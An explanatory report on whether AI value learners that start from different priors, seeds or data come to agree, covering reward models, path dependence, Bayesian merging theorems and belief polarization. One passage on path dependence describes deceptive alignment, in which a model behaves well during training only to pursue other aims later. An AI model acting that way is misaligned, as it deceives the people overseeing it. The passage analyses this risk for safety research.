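# Do value learners that start from different data converge?

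## What does it mean for two value learners to converge?

A value learner is a system that infers what people want or approve of from evidence such as their choices, their ratings or example answers. Value learning exists because people are bad at writing down their wishes as explicit rules for a machine, and even small errors in such rules can lead to bad results. *What is ambitious value learning?* discusses the boldest form, in which a system would infer a complete utility function (a numerical score for every possible course of events) from human behaviour and then pursue it more capably than people can. Developers use a more modest form for chatbots, training them on example answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better.

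Two value learners converge when the difference between them shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. If learners that study the same people fail to converge, some of their values come from incidental details of training rather than from the people. But this definition doesn't specify which difference has to shrink, and learners can agree in one respect while disagreeing in another.

Take two systems, L and M, that learn from pairwise comparisons. Someone asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business. One answer says bluntly that it is a bad idea, and the other lays out the considerations and leaves the decision open. Suppose 73 of every 100 raters prefer the blunt answer. A common way to learn from such data is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score $r$ and lets the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between scores:

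$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 1 between two scores gives a probability of 73%, so L might learn scores of 2 and 1 while M learns 7 and 6. Their predictions would match exactly, even though each of M's scores is 5 higher than L's. The data doesn't determine how either system would handle a question about a friend's marriage.

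### How a language model acquires values

A large language model learns values in stages. First, in pretraining, the developer trains a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, the starting point for further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model to imitate example answers by making those answers more probable. Many developers then train a separate reward model, which learns from human judgments to score answers.

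The preference optimization stage adjusts the language model itself to favour the answers people judged better. One widely used method, PPO, pushes the model towards answers with high reward scores and penalises it for drifting far from where it started. Another, DPO, trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed values through these stages by putting 550 value-laden questions to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at many points in training. A classifier marked each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the change in the models' stances, often very early in the stage, and preference optimization on a standard data set changed them little. That small effect seems to come more from the data than from the method, because the preferred and rejected answers in such data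 sets express nearly the same values. When the researchers built a data set with a clear contrast in values, preference optimization did change the models' stances.

### What can differ between two learners

A learner's starting point is everything fixed before it sees the data being compared. For a learner that reasons with explicit probabilities, this is the prior, the probabilities it holds before seeing the evidence. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. For a language model, the starting point includes the base model, any earlier training data and the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights. What counts as the starting point depends on the comparison. Fine-tuning examples, for instance, are part of it in a study of preference optimization but count as data in a study of the whole pipeline.

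The data can also differ, in source or in sample. The source is the population or process that generates the data, and the sample is the particular data a learner sees. Two learners with the same source and different samples will disagree somewhat by chance, but the disagreement shrinks as the samples grow. If L and M each see 100 judgments from the raters above, the shares they observe will typically differ by about six percentage points. With 10,000 judgments each, the gap is about 0.6 points.

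Value learners that learn from groups with different values should end up with different values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 200 survey questions that most American Democrats answer differently from most Republicans. They fine-tuned copies of one Llama model on eleven mixtures of the two parties' majority answers, from all Democratic to all Republican. Among the answers that matched either party's majority, the share matching the Democratic one ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 across the models. A value learner should respond to its data in this way, but the size of the response is worrying. When the models answered without reasoning first, they favored one party more strongly than their data did, so two learners can end up further apart than the groups they learned from.

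Sources can also differ in their values without anyone planning it. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of one Llama model's stances by 38 percentage points, while Alpaca barely changed that share and raised the supportive share by 15 points. Presumably few developers consider immigration when they choose between these data sets.

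A random seed, by contrast, carries no information about what anybody wants. Learners that differ only in seed should therefore end in the same place, and any lasting gap between them is an artefact. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data with identical settings and had each one score the same answer about who created Superman. The scores varied widely. Part of the spread may be harmless because, as with L and M, adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a question doesn't change how it ranks the answers.

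### Which difference has to shrink

We can compare L and M on their predictions of human choices, the reward functions they infer, and their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Agreement on predictions is the easiest to get and to check, but it does not guarantee agreement on rewards, even in the simplest model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant $C(x)$ to all the scores for a prompt $x$ does not change how well the model fits the comparisons. They had to add a term to the training objective that pulls the scores of each pair towards zero before they could sensibly take a median or a minimum across reward models. Harder ambiguities arise when people's choices contain mistakes, because the same choice can then reflect different wants.

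Two value learners can agree on familiar inputs and still disagree on unfamiliar ones, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a talk to AI safety researchers, gives a toy example in which a classifier is trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another, and the colours are then swapped. A rule about colour and a rule about form fit the training data equally well, but they classify the swapped shapes differently. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that networks with equal performance on the training data can compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. They consider this a problem for alignment because most current methods shape the training data and affect the model's internal computation only indirectly.

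The toy example also shows, however, that convergence does not prove correctness. According to the talk, classifiers always pick colour. The data leave the answer open, but the learners converge anyway because they share a bias towards the same solution. In the same way, two value learners can agree perfectly on a rule that nobody intended.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether reward models that are about equally accurate on familiar data also prefer the same new answers. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. For example, the medium-sized models averaged 69.3% accuracy on the summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The researchers then had the reward models pick the best of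 16 new answers. Two models from different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time.

Two models that are each right 69% of the time can be wrong about different pairs, so equal accuracy doesn't show that they make the same predictions. Choosing a single winner from 16 answers is a severe test of agreement, because near-ties would produce many disagreements that don't matter. Near-ties can't explain all the disagreement, though, because reward models from other pretraining seeds gave the answers a model scored highest markedly lower scores than models that shared its pretraining did. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 278 models that differed only in seed. They reached similar pretraining loss but generalised very differently after fine-tuning.

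Two models can behave alike after training and still respond differently to a new instruction. Liu and colleagues compared models that all leaned Democratic after two stages of training, then instructed them to give the Republican majority's answer. Models that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39% of the relevant questions, compared with 14% for models that had leaned Democratic since the first stage. Some of this gap may reflect how strongly the models leaned, since any model with an agreement score above 0.6 counted as leaning Democratic. Still, a single score at the end of training is weak evidence that two learners have converged.

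### Path dependence

Let $\theta_0$ be a starting point, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the data in order of arrival, and $A(\theta_0; z_1, \dots, z_n)$ the trained learner. Let $d$ measure how much two learners differ in the respect being studied. Training is path-dependent if changing $\theta_0$, or reordering the same data, produces a difference $d$ that does not shrink to zero as $n$ grows.

The last condition matters most. Suppose L begins as if it had already seen one vote for the blunt answer and one against, and M as if it had seen one for and nine against. Their initial estimates are 50% and 10%. After 100 real votes, 73 of them for the blunt answer, the estimates are 72.5% and 67.3%. After 10,000 votes in the same proportion, they differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The effect of the starting point fades as votes accumulate, so this is not path dependence. A theorem on the merging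 of opinions gives general conditions for this kind of agreement.

*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) makes the same distinction for historical processes in general. A process is outcome-dependent if the past affects what happens next, and equilibrium-dependent if it affects the long-run distribution of outcomes. Two urn processes show the difference. In both, you start with one maroon ball and one brown ball, then repeatedly draw a ball at random and put it back with one more ball. In the Polya process, the added ball is the same colour as the one drawn, and the proportions can settle at any ratio, depending on the early draws. If the added ball is the opposite colour, the early draws still affect the next few, but the proportions always approach half and half in the long run.

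In the Polya process, the urn's state depends on how many balls of each color have been drawn but not on their order, so three maroon draws and one brown leave it the same whichever came first. Page calls such a process "phat-dependent" and reserves "path-dependent" for processes in which the order can matter. This report uses "path-dependent" more broadly, for any lasting dependence on the starting point or the order. If a learner updates a prior over fixed hypotheses and treats the votes as independent draws, their order doesn't affect its conclusions, because it multiplies their probabilities together. Such a learner can be path-dependent only through its prior.

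The order of the training data can affect what a neural network learns, because each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one. An example can therefore have a different effect early in training than late. Experiments that vary the seed tend to mix the effect of order with that of the initial weights, since a seed often sets both. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) varied only the order, and found that models went through the same phases of learning but spent different amounts of time in each. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), a model fine-tuned on two data sets in turn could learn to report which stage a name came from, with 79.8% accuracy on names held out from that exercise. This shows that the model retains information about order, but not that order changes its values. Liu and colleagues came closer to showing a difference in values when they found that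 applying DPO before GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, exaggerated the imbalance in the data much less than applying them in the opposite order.

People may be path-dependent too, which would complicate value learners' target. In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, the post's writer accepts that someone who hears a convincing moral argument A but not B may adopt different life goals from someone who hears B but not A. In the terms above, these two people have different samples, and hearing both arguments might reconcile them. A commenter raises the harder case, in which both people hear everything but in different orders, and only hopes that order rarely determines whether something important to a person stays important.

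### High and low path dependence in machine learning

Page cites the Ergodic Theorem, which sets a high bar for claims that history has a lasting influence. If a process has finitely many states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route from every state to every other, it has a unique long-run distribution regardless of where it starts. But there can be so many states that the process would take too long to reach that distribution for the prediction to be meaningful. This caveat applies to neural networks, which have astronomically many possible settings and which developers stop training after a finite time. We therefore can't determine from theory alone how much a network's history matters.

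*How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes two ways training might behave. Under high path dependence, training runs can produce very different models depending on the route each one takes, and features learned early affect which features can form later. Under low path dependence, similar training processes arrive at essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early on. The speaker cites evidence for both. Repeated fine-tunings of BERT, an early language model, on the same data sometimes generalised in completely different ways, and reinforcement learning runs with identical setups can succeed or fail. The evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, where a network trained on arithmetic performs poorly for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. It also includes work showing that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, finds particular solutions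 about as often as one would by randomly sampling weights and keeping only the samples that perform well.

The speaker leaned slightly towards low path dependence. The grokking evidence seems weak for values, because it comes from arithmetic, where there is one exact answer for a network to find, and human judgments about good answers are less definite.

The degree of path dependence matters for alignment because it affects when safety work can take effect. If path dependence is high, researchers can learn a good deal about the finished model by checking it halfway through training, and an early intervention can last. But two laboratories following nearly the same recipe may get models with different values, so a safety result from one may not apply to the other. If path dependence is low, results are more likely to apply across laboratories, but late reorganisations inside the network can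 invalidate the findings of an early check. The talk's own concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only to pursue other aims later. Its behaviour during training is the same as that of a sincerely aligned model, so which of the two emerges depends on the biases of the training process. The way to estimate the odds differs between high and low path dependence.

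The speaker also allows that reality may lie anywhere on a continuum between them. The answer may differ between kinds of training. Liu and colleagues took models that already leaned towards one party and gave them a second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture, which removed the lean however strong it was at first. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started.

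## When must learners with different priors come to agree?

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two learners with different priors will come to agree about the future if they watch the same evidence and their priors agree on what is possible. Statisticians and philosophers have often used such results to defend reasoning from subjective priors. *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, by Zaffora Blando, quotes several who argue that good evidence outweighs people's initial differences. If the same were true of value learners, developers could worry much less about the choice of prior. That depends on the theorem's conditions, one of which is much harder to meet than it looks.

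### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose an endless sequence of raters each choose between answers A and B, and let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be their choices. Two learners have priors $P$ and $Q$ over entire infinite sequences of choices, so each assigns probabilities to short-run events, such as the next three raters all choosing A, and to long-run events, such as A's share settling above 60%.

The theorem assumes that both learners see the same growing record of choices and update by Bayes's rule. After $n$ choices, a learner's probability for an event is its prior probability for that event conditional on those choices. Neural networks learn by gradient descent instead, so the theorem can serve as a benchmark for them but doesn't predict that they will agree.

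The last condition is that $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, which means that every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. The converse need not hold, so an event with probability zero under $Q$ may have positive probability under $P$.

Under these conditions the total variation distance between the two learners,

$$d_n = \sup_E \big| P(E \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) - Q(E \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \big|,$$

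shrinks to zero with probability one according to $Q$. Here $E$ ranges over every event about the choices, including those that no finite record could settle. This is a very strong form of agreement, because a single event on which the learners still differ is enough to keep $d_n$ large.

Because the guarantee holds "according to $Q$", the learner with prior $Q$ is certain that the two will merge, but the learner with prior $P$ may not be. Both are certain only if absolute continuity holds in both directions. As Stewart and Nielsen point out in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1994 that absolute continuity is also necessary for this kind of merging, so no weaker condition can guarantee it.

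*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that a technical assumption, countable additivity, is also needed to guarantee agreement. Under this assumption, the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up in the usual way. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference don't require it, and two learners who satisfy those axioms can have compatible priors and still disagree forever.

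### Why the theorem holds

The standard proof follows the likelihood ratio

$$Z_n = \frac{Q(x_1, \dots, x_n)}{P(x_1, \dots, x_n)},$$

which measures how much better $Q$ predicted the record than $P$ did. When the next choice $x$ arrives, the ratio gets multiplied by $Q(x \mid \text{record}) / P(x \mid \text{record})$. The average of this factor, weighted by $P$'s own probabilities, is

$$\sum_x P(x \mid \text{record}) \, \frac{Q(x \mid \text{record})}{P(x \mid \text{record})} = \sum_x Q(x \mid \text{record}) = 1.$$

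So under $P$, the ratio's expected next value equals its present value, which makes the ratio a martingale. A martingale that never goes below zero cannot keep swinging between two levels forever, so $Z_n$ settles at some limit $Z$.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, derives an exact formula that connects this ratio to the disagreement between the learners:

$$d_n = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\,|Z - Z_n| \;\big|\; x_1, \dots, x_n\big]}{2 Z_n}.$$

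The numerator is the expected distance, under $P$, between the ratio's current value and its limit, and it goes to zero as the ratio settles. Absolute continuity guarantees that the denominator stays away from zero, again with probability one under $Q$. Intuitively, if the learners still disagreed sharply about some future event, finding out whether it happened would favour one of them and move the ratio. Once the ratio has stopped moving, no such disagreement can remain.

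Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, give another proof of the theorem, using bets. Suppose the learners disagree by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ infinitely often. Each time, they can make a bet from which each expects to gain one dollar, with stakes that never need to exceed $2/\varepsilon$. By the law of large numbers, each learner is then certain that they will gain an average of one dollar per bet in the long run. Since one learner's gains are the other's losses, each is certain of an event that the other considers impossible, which contradicts absolute continuity.

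### Two learners with opposite priors

Take L and M from the earlier voting example, but now start L with one imaginary choice for A and nine against, and M with the reverse. Statisticians write these priors as Beta(1,9) and Beta(9,1). Each spreads its probability over every possible share of raters who prefer A, so neither learner rules out anything that the other allows. After $k$ choices for A out of $n$, a learner with prior Beta$(a,b)$ has the estimate

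$$\frac{a + k}{a + b + n}.$$

L starts with a probability of 0.10 that the next rater will choose A, and M starts with 0.90. If 600 of the first 1,000 choices are for A, L moves to 601/1,010, or about 0.595, and M to 609/1,010, or about 0.603. The gap between them shrinks from 0.80 to about 0.008.

After these 1,000 choices, the record is about 25 times as probable under M's prior as under L's. If the share stays at 60%, this likelihood ratio levels off, as the proof requires, at $(0.6/0.4)^8$, or about 26, so further choices add almost no evidence about which prior was better.

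The total variation distance $d_n$ falls much more slowly than the gap between the estimates. QuantEcon shows that in this kind of model $d_n$ equals the distance between the learners' posteriors for the share, and its approximation gives a $d_n$ of still about 0.20 here. The learners differ by that much on whether A's long-run share is above 59.9%, for example, with L giving this a probability of about 40% and M about 60%. Two learners can therefore make nearly the same prediction about the next rater and still give noticeably different answers to a precise question about the whole population.

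The theorem does not guarantee that L and M will come to agree if the true share is exactly 0.6. Both spread their probability smoothly over a continuum, so both give probability zero to any exact share, and the theorem allows exceptions on events of probability zero. It guarantees only that the exceptional shares, taken together, have probability zero. QuantEcon covers the case of a fixed share with a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. When the share is fixed, each learner's posterior approaches the same bell curve, centred on the observed share, so the two posteriors approach each other.

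### A prior that excludes the truth

A broad learner has a uniform prior over all shares from 0 to 1, while a narrow learner's prior is uniform from 0 to 0.5. Perhaps the narrow learner's designer was sure that a majority could never choose A.

The broad learner allows every possibility that the narrow one does, so the narrow learner is certain that they will merge. The broad learner sees only a 50% chance of merging, because it gives a 50% probability to the share being above 0.5. An exercise in the QuantEcon lecture shows that $d_n$ equals the broad learner's current probability that the share exceeds 0.5. This probability falls to zero and the learners merge if the true share is 0.3, but it rises to one if the true share is 0.6.

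In the second case, the narrow learner's estimate approaches 0.5, the upper limit of its prior. The estimate is about 0.498 after 600 of 1,000 choices for A and settles at 0.5 with more data, while the broad learner settles at 0.6. More data cannot close this gap, so this is a clear case of path dependence. The narrow learner cannot detect its error by updating, because Bayes's rule only moves probability among the possibilities its prior allows. A second narrow learner, with a differently shaped prior over the same range, would converge on the same wrong answer.

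Two learners may never come to agree even if both give positive probability to every finite record they might see. QuantEcon considers one learner that is certain the share is 0.30 and another that is certain it is 0.75. Any finite run of choices could occur under either share, so neither learner rules one out. But each gives probability zero to the long-run share that the other expects. Neither ever changes its estimate, so the gap in their forecasts for the next choice stays at 0.45 and $d_n$ stays at 1. Absolute continuity concerns infinite sequences, so two priors can violate it completely even when they agree on which finite records are possible.

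### Separate samples from the same source

So far the learners have watched the same raters. If two developers each hire their own raters from one population, their learners see different samples from the same source, and the Blackwell-Dubins theorem no longer applies. The learners' estimates must still approach each other if both learners have posterior consistency, which means that each learner's posterior concentrates around the true answer as its data accumulate.

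Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that a learner's posterior concentrates on the true parameter value, except for a set of values to which its prior gives probability zero. This exception is harmless for L and M, since both converge on the true share if it is strictly between 0 and 1. QuantEcon notes that it can matter in richer models. In 1986, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman studied a learner that has to estimate the centre of a distribution without knowing the shape of the errors around it. No finite list of parameters describes all the possible shapes. With a standard prior over shapes, the posterior can fail to concentrate on the true centre, even when the prior does not exclude it. Modelling what people want from every possible conversation is surely closer to this problem than to estimating one share, so it would be unwise to assume that the posterior will concentrate on the truth.

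Learners with separate samples also reach a weaker form of agreement. Suppose L and M each see 1,000 different raters from a population in which 60% prefer A. Their observed shares will typically differ by about 2.2 percentage points, more than the 0.8 points that remain from their priors. As the samples grow, their estimates still converge, but the total variation distance between their posteriors does not shrink. The chance gap between the samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but each posterior narrows at the same rate, so the two overlap no more than before. Under the bell-curve approximation, the average distance stays near 0.39 however large the samples become. The learners can agree ever more closely about the next rater, but each remains a little too confident of its own estimate for their posteriors to merge in Blackwell and Dubins's sense.

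### Weak merging

In 1994, Kalai and Lehrer introduced a less demanding standard called weak merging. It requires the learners' forecasts to converge only for the next observation, or for any fixed number of future observations, rather than for the entire future.

Learners who see the same data can meet one standard without meeting the other. In another QuantEcon exercise, each observation is a number with random noise of standard deviation 1. One learner expects an average of zero at every step, and the other expects an average of $c/\sqrt{m}$ at step $m$. Their forecasts for the next observation converge, because $c/\sqrt{m}$ goes to zero. But the differences shrink so slowly that an infinite run of observations would be enough to tell with certainty which learner was right, so $d_n$ stays at 1. If the second learner instead expects $c/m$, the differences shrink fast enough for the learners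 to merge fully. When $c = 2$, the distance $d_n$ falls to 0.08 after 100 observations.

Weak merging also connects a learner to the truth in the voting example. Pomatto and colleagues point out that if $Q$ is read as the process that really generates the data, merging means that the learner's forecasts become accurate. L does not merge with the truth in the strong sense. If the true share is exactly 0.6, the long-run share is certain to be 0.6, but L always gives that exact value a probability of zero. L's forecast for the next rater still approaches 0.6, which is arguably all the accuracy a system needs if it chooses one answer at a time. Strong merging matters more for a system that plans over a very long future.

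### Uncertain evidence and limited computation

Bayes's rule treats each observation as certain. Evidence about what people want is often murkier than that: a rater's click may have been a slip, or a comment may have been sarcastic. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If experience changes a learner's probabilities for some possibilities $E_1, E_2, \dots$ without making any of them certain, the learner revises its probability for everything else in proportion:

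$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = \sum_i P_{\text{old}}(A \mid E_i) \, P_{\text{new}}(E_i).$$

Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, found that learners' opinions still merge when the evidence is uncertain but solid, and that they generally don't when it is fluid. Solid evidence gives both learners the same new probabilities for what they observed. For example, both might conclude that there is a 90% chance a rater meant to choose A. With fluid evidence, each learner's new probabilities depend on its old ones. Suppose the rater's click multiplies each learner's odds that the rater meant A by nine. The same click then moves a learner that started at 10% to 50%, and one that started at 90% to almost 99%.

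Stewart and Nielsen set out extra conditions that learners must meet to agree, even when their evidence is solid. A learner's current probabilities must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, and events it considered sufficiently improbable at the start must stay improbable through every update. They also extend the result from pairs of learners to whole sets. If every prior in the set is a mixture of finitely many priors that agree on what is possible, and each pair meets the conditions for merging, then the whole set merges, and the same amount of evidence is enough for all of them. The result also applies to a single learner that works with a range of priors because it cannot settle on one.

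Real learners face another limit, because a computer can only hold a prior that some program can calculate. Zaffora Blando studied such learners using algorithmic randomness, the theory of which individual sequences count as patternless. A sequence is random relative to a prior if it passes every statistical test that a program can specify and that a learner with that prior would expect it to pass. If a learner is certain that the share of A is 0.6, for instance, the share of A in any sequence that is random for that learner must approach 0.6. Zaffora Blando proved that if every sequence that is random for one learner is also random for the other, the two will merge. The result holds for most standard definitions of randomness.

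Agreement about randomness is a stricter condition than the theorem's absolute continuity, because the first implies the second but not the reverse. But it makes the assumption easier to interpret, because it requires the learners to agree about which large-scale regularities the data will show. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, apply the approach to forecasts of the next observation. They characterise random sequences by whether the learners' one-step disagreements, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, have a finite sum. That partly answers the worry about exceptions of probability zero, because it identifies particular sequences on which merging occurs.

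### Is absolute continuity a reasonable assumption?

Miller and Sanchirico think that the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. Their proof uses bets to show that any lasting disagreement directly violates absolute continuity. They argue that unless someone can justify absolute continuity independently, assuming it amounts to assuming that the learners will converge.

They develop the objection further in a second paper. A prior can be pictured as an infinite tree in which each node is a possible record of choices so far and has a probability that the next choice will be A. Any assignment of probabilities to nodes is a legitimate prior. When the learner observes a choice, Bayes's rule only moves it along a branch to the next node, where the prior had already fixed the forecast. Nothing in this procedure makes two learners' forecasts more alike further out in the tree.

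Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, draw priors at random. For a wide range of ways to draw them, a random prior has no chance of merging with any fixed prior, even weakly. They report the same result when both priors are random. In one of their examples, each node's probability is independently set to 1/3 or 2/3 with equal chance. Even if the fixed prior also uses only those two values, which gives merging its best chance, the learners will differ by 1/3 at about half the nodes they pass, forever. Freedman had worked out a similar case in 1966, with each node's probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

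The mathematics is hard to dispute, but these random priors may not resemble any learner worth building. When the nodes are independent, the past carries no information about the future, so a learner might forecast 31% after 1,000 choices and 87% after the next one for no reason. Miller and Sanchirico concede in a note that absolute continuity is reasonable for some restricted classes of model. The classic example treats observations as independent draws from a distribution with finitely many unknown parameters, as L and M do.

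Only countably many priors are computable, so by Miller and Sanchirico's theorem a random draw has probability zero of hitting any of them. Every computable prior is therefore untypical in their sense, and the typical case is a poor guide to the cases that developers face. This doesn't prove that computable learners merge, since it is easy to program one learner that is certain of a 30% share and another that is certain of 75%.

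Given these replies, the theorem still holds for many practical models, but so does Miller and Sanchirico's main point. The learners agree because they share a model, and rationality alone would not be enough. If two value learners both assume, for example, that raters choose independently and that raters' tastes never change, they already agree on most of what they could have disagreed about.

*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (Vovk, 2023) does without absolute continuity. It imagines a sceptic who bets play money against two forecasters, starting with one unit against each and never going into debt. The sceptic has a strategy which guarantees that either the forecasts for the entire future converge or the sceptic's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit. The forecasters don't have to be Bayesian, and their initial forecasts can be incompatible to any degree.

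For forecasts of the next observation only, Vovk cites a version with numbers. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the sceptic's capital against the two forecasters, and let $g_i$ be the gap between their probabilities that choice $i$ will be A. Then the sceptic can ensure that

$$\ln K_1 + \ln K_2 \ge \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i^2.$$

If two learners differ by 0.1 on each of 1,000 choices, the right-hand side is 10, so the sceptic has multiplied the stake against at least one of them by $e^5$, or about 148. The broad and narrow learners differ by 0.1 when the true share is 0.6, and in that case the sceptic would win against the narrow one.

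If learners keep disagreeing about observable data they share, at least one of them must therefore be predicting badly, and a developer who compares their prediction records can find out which. The learner with the narrow prior can't correct itself, because no amount of evidence will lead it to a hypothesis its prior excludes. Someone else has to look at its losses and change the model.

### How fast do learners merge?

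The Blackwell-Dubins theorem gives no rate of convergence. Vovk notes that, as far as he knows, every result about forecasts of the entire future has this limitation, whereas results about forecasts of the next observation can have explicit bounds like the one above.

In the voting example, the distance between L and M shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. It is about 0.20 after 1,000 choices and 0.065 after 10,000, and it takes more than 400,000 choices to reach 0.01. Convergence takes longer when one prior gives very little weight to the region containing the true value. QuantEcon simulated 80 sequences for learners with priors Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1), with true shares drawn from the first learner's prior. After 2,000 observations, the average distance was still 0.30. The slowest sequences had true shares below 0.4%, where the second learner's prior has almost no weight.

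Strong priors also slow convergence. If L's prior is Beta(100,900) and M's is Beta(900,100), the learners still start at 0.10 and 0.90, and the theorem still applies. But after the same 1,000 choices, 600 of them for A, their estimates are 0.35 and 0.75. A developer who stopped collecting data at that point would have two systems that predict opposite majorities, because the theorem guarantees only that they would eventually agree.

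The distance doesn't have to fall steadily, either. QuantEcon constructs a case with five possible outcomes in which the distance starts at 0.20. After one observation it rises to 0.23 on average, even when the average is calculated with the probabilities of the learner who is certain of merging. After a second observation it drops to zero. The rise is temporary because both learners know what each observation means. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showed in 2016 that when learners are unsure how to interpret the evidence, their disagreement can last.

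## How can the same evidence drive rational learners apart?

People who disagree sometimes disagree more after studying the same evidence. The best-known example is the death penalty experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views, half for capital punishment and half against. The students read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. They saw each study's result first, then its method, some criticisms and a reply.

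Supporters found the pro-deterrence study better conducted and more convincing, and opponents preferred the other one. Students could rate the studies this way without changing their opinions. But after reading both, supporters reported moving an average of 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, on a scale from −8 to 8, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it.

Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people for *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* and found the same pattern, with even larger shifts. But they doubt that the two sides actually moved apart, because the participants were judging their own change of mind. They say no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found polarization. The original design also had no control group, because every student read both studies.

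Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned other participants to see different numbers of supporting and opposing studies. Among people with moderate initial views, each supporting study raised belief in deterrence by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each opposing study lowered it by about 0.24. People with extreme views showed no sign of moving against the evidence either. However, Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that a few people moved from a moderate position to a more extreme one after seeing mixed evidence.

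Polarization of this kind therefore seems much rarer than the experiment's fame suggests. When it does occur, it can be consistent with Bayes's rule, so Ross and Anderson were wrong to write in 1982 that it conflicts with "any normative strategy imaginable" for taking in evidence.

### A condition for polarization

Let $A$ be a claim and $E$ some evidence that two learners share. In terms of odds, Bayes's rule is

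$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\text{not } A \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio. A learner's belief in $A$ rises if this ratio is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart conclude that if neither of two learners starts out certain about $A$, the evidence polarizes them on $A$ exactly when the ratio is below 1 for the learner who starts with the lower probability and above 1 for the other. If they start with equal probabilities, the ratios only need to lie on opposite sides of 1. The condition applies to long records as well as single observations, since $E$ can stand for everything the learners have seen.

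Bayes's rule allows the two learners' ratios to fall on opposite sides of 1. Each learner has to estimate how probable the evidence would be if $A$ were true, and their estimates can differ.

In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two learners are about to watch a coin toss. One gives a claim $G$ a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9, but both consider the toss fair and unrelated to $G$. Let $A$ be the claim that either the coin lands heads and $G$ is true, or it lands tails and $G$ is false. Both learners give $A$ a probability of 0.5. For the first learner, this is $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5$.

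The coin lands heads. $A$ is then true only if $G$ is, so the first learner's probability for $A$ drops to 0.1 and the second's rises to 0.9. The likelihood ratio for heads was 1/9 for the first learner and 9 for the second. Tails would have separated them just as far, but the first learner's probability would have risen and the second's would have fallen.

The learners already disagreed this much about $G$ before the toss, so the total variation distance between them is 0.8 both before and after it. The toss only connected $G$ to a claim on which they had happened to agree. But shared evidence can also increase this distance. In another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two polling experts learn who has won two primaries, and the distance between them grows from 7/24 to 1/3.

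Neither learner in the coin example could have predicted which way its own belief would move, since heads and tails were equally likely. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that predictable polarization is always irrational under the standard Bayesian assumptions, because a learner that expects to become more confident in a claim should be more confident already. Dorst argues that predictable polarization can still be rational if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the rational response to it isn't obvious. Without such ambiguity, the likelihood-ratio condition makes polarization rational only when the learners couldn't have predicted it.

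### Background beliefs that reverse the evidence

The coin example is artificial, but ordinary background beliefs can have the same effect. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both can see that white is winning. One believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the other believes Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is.

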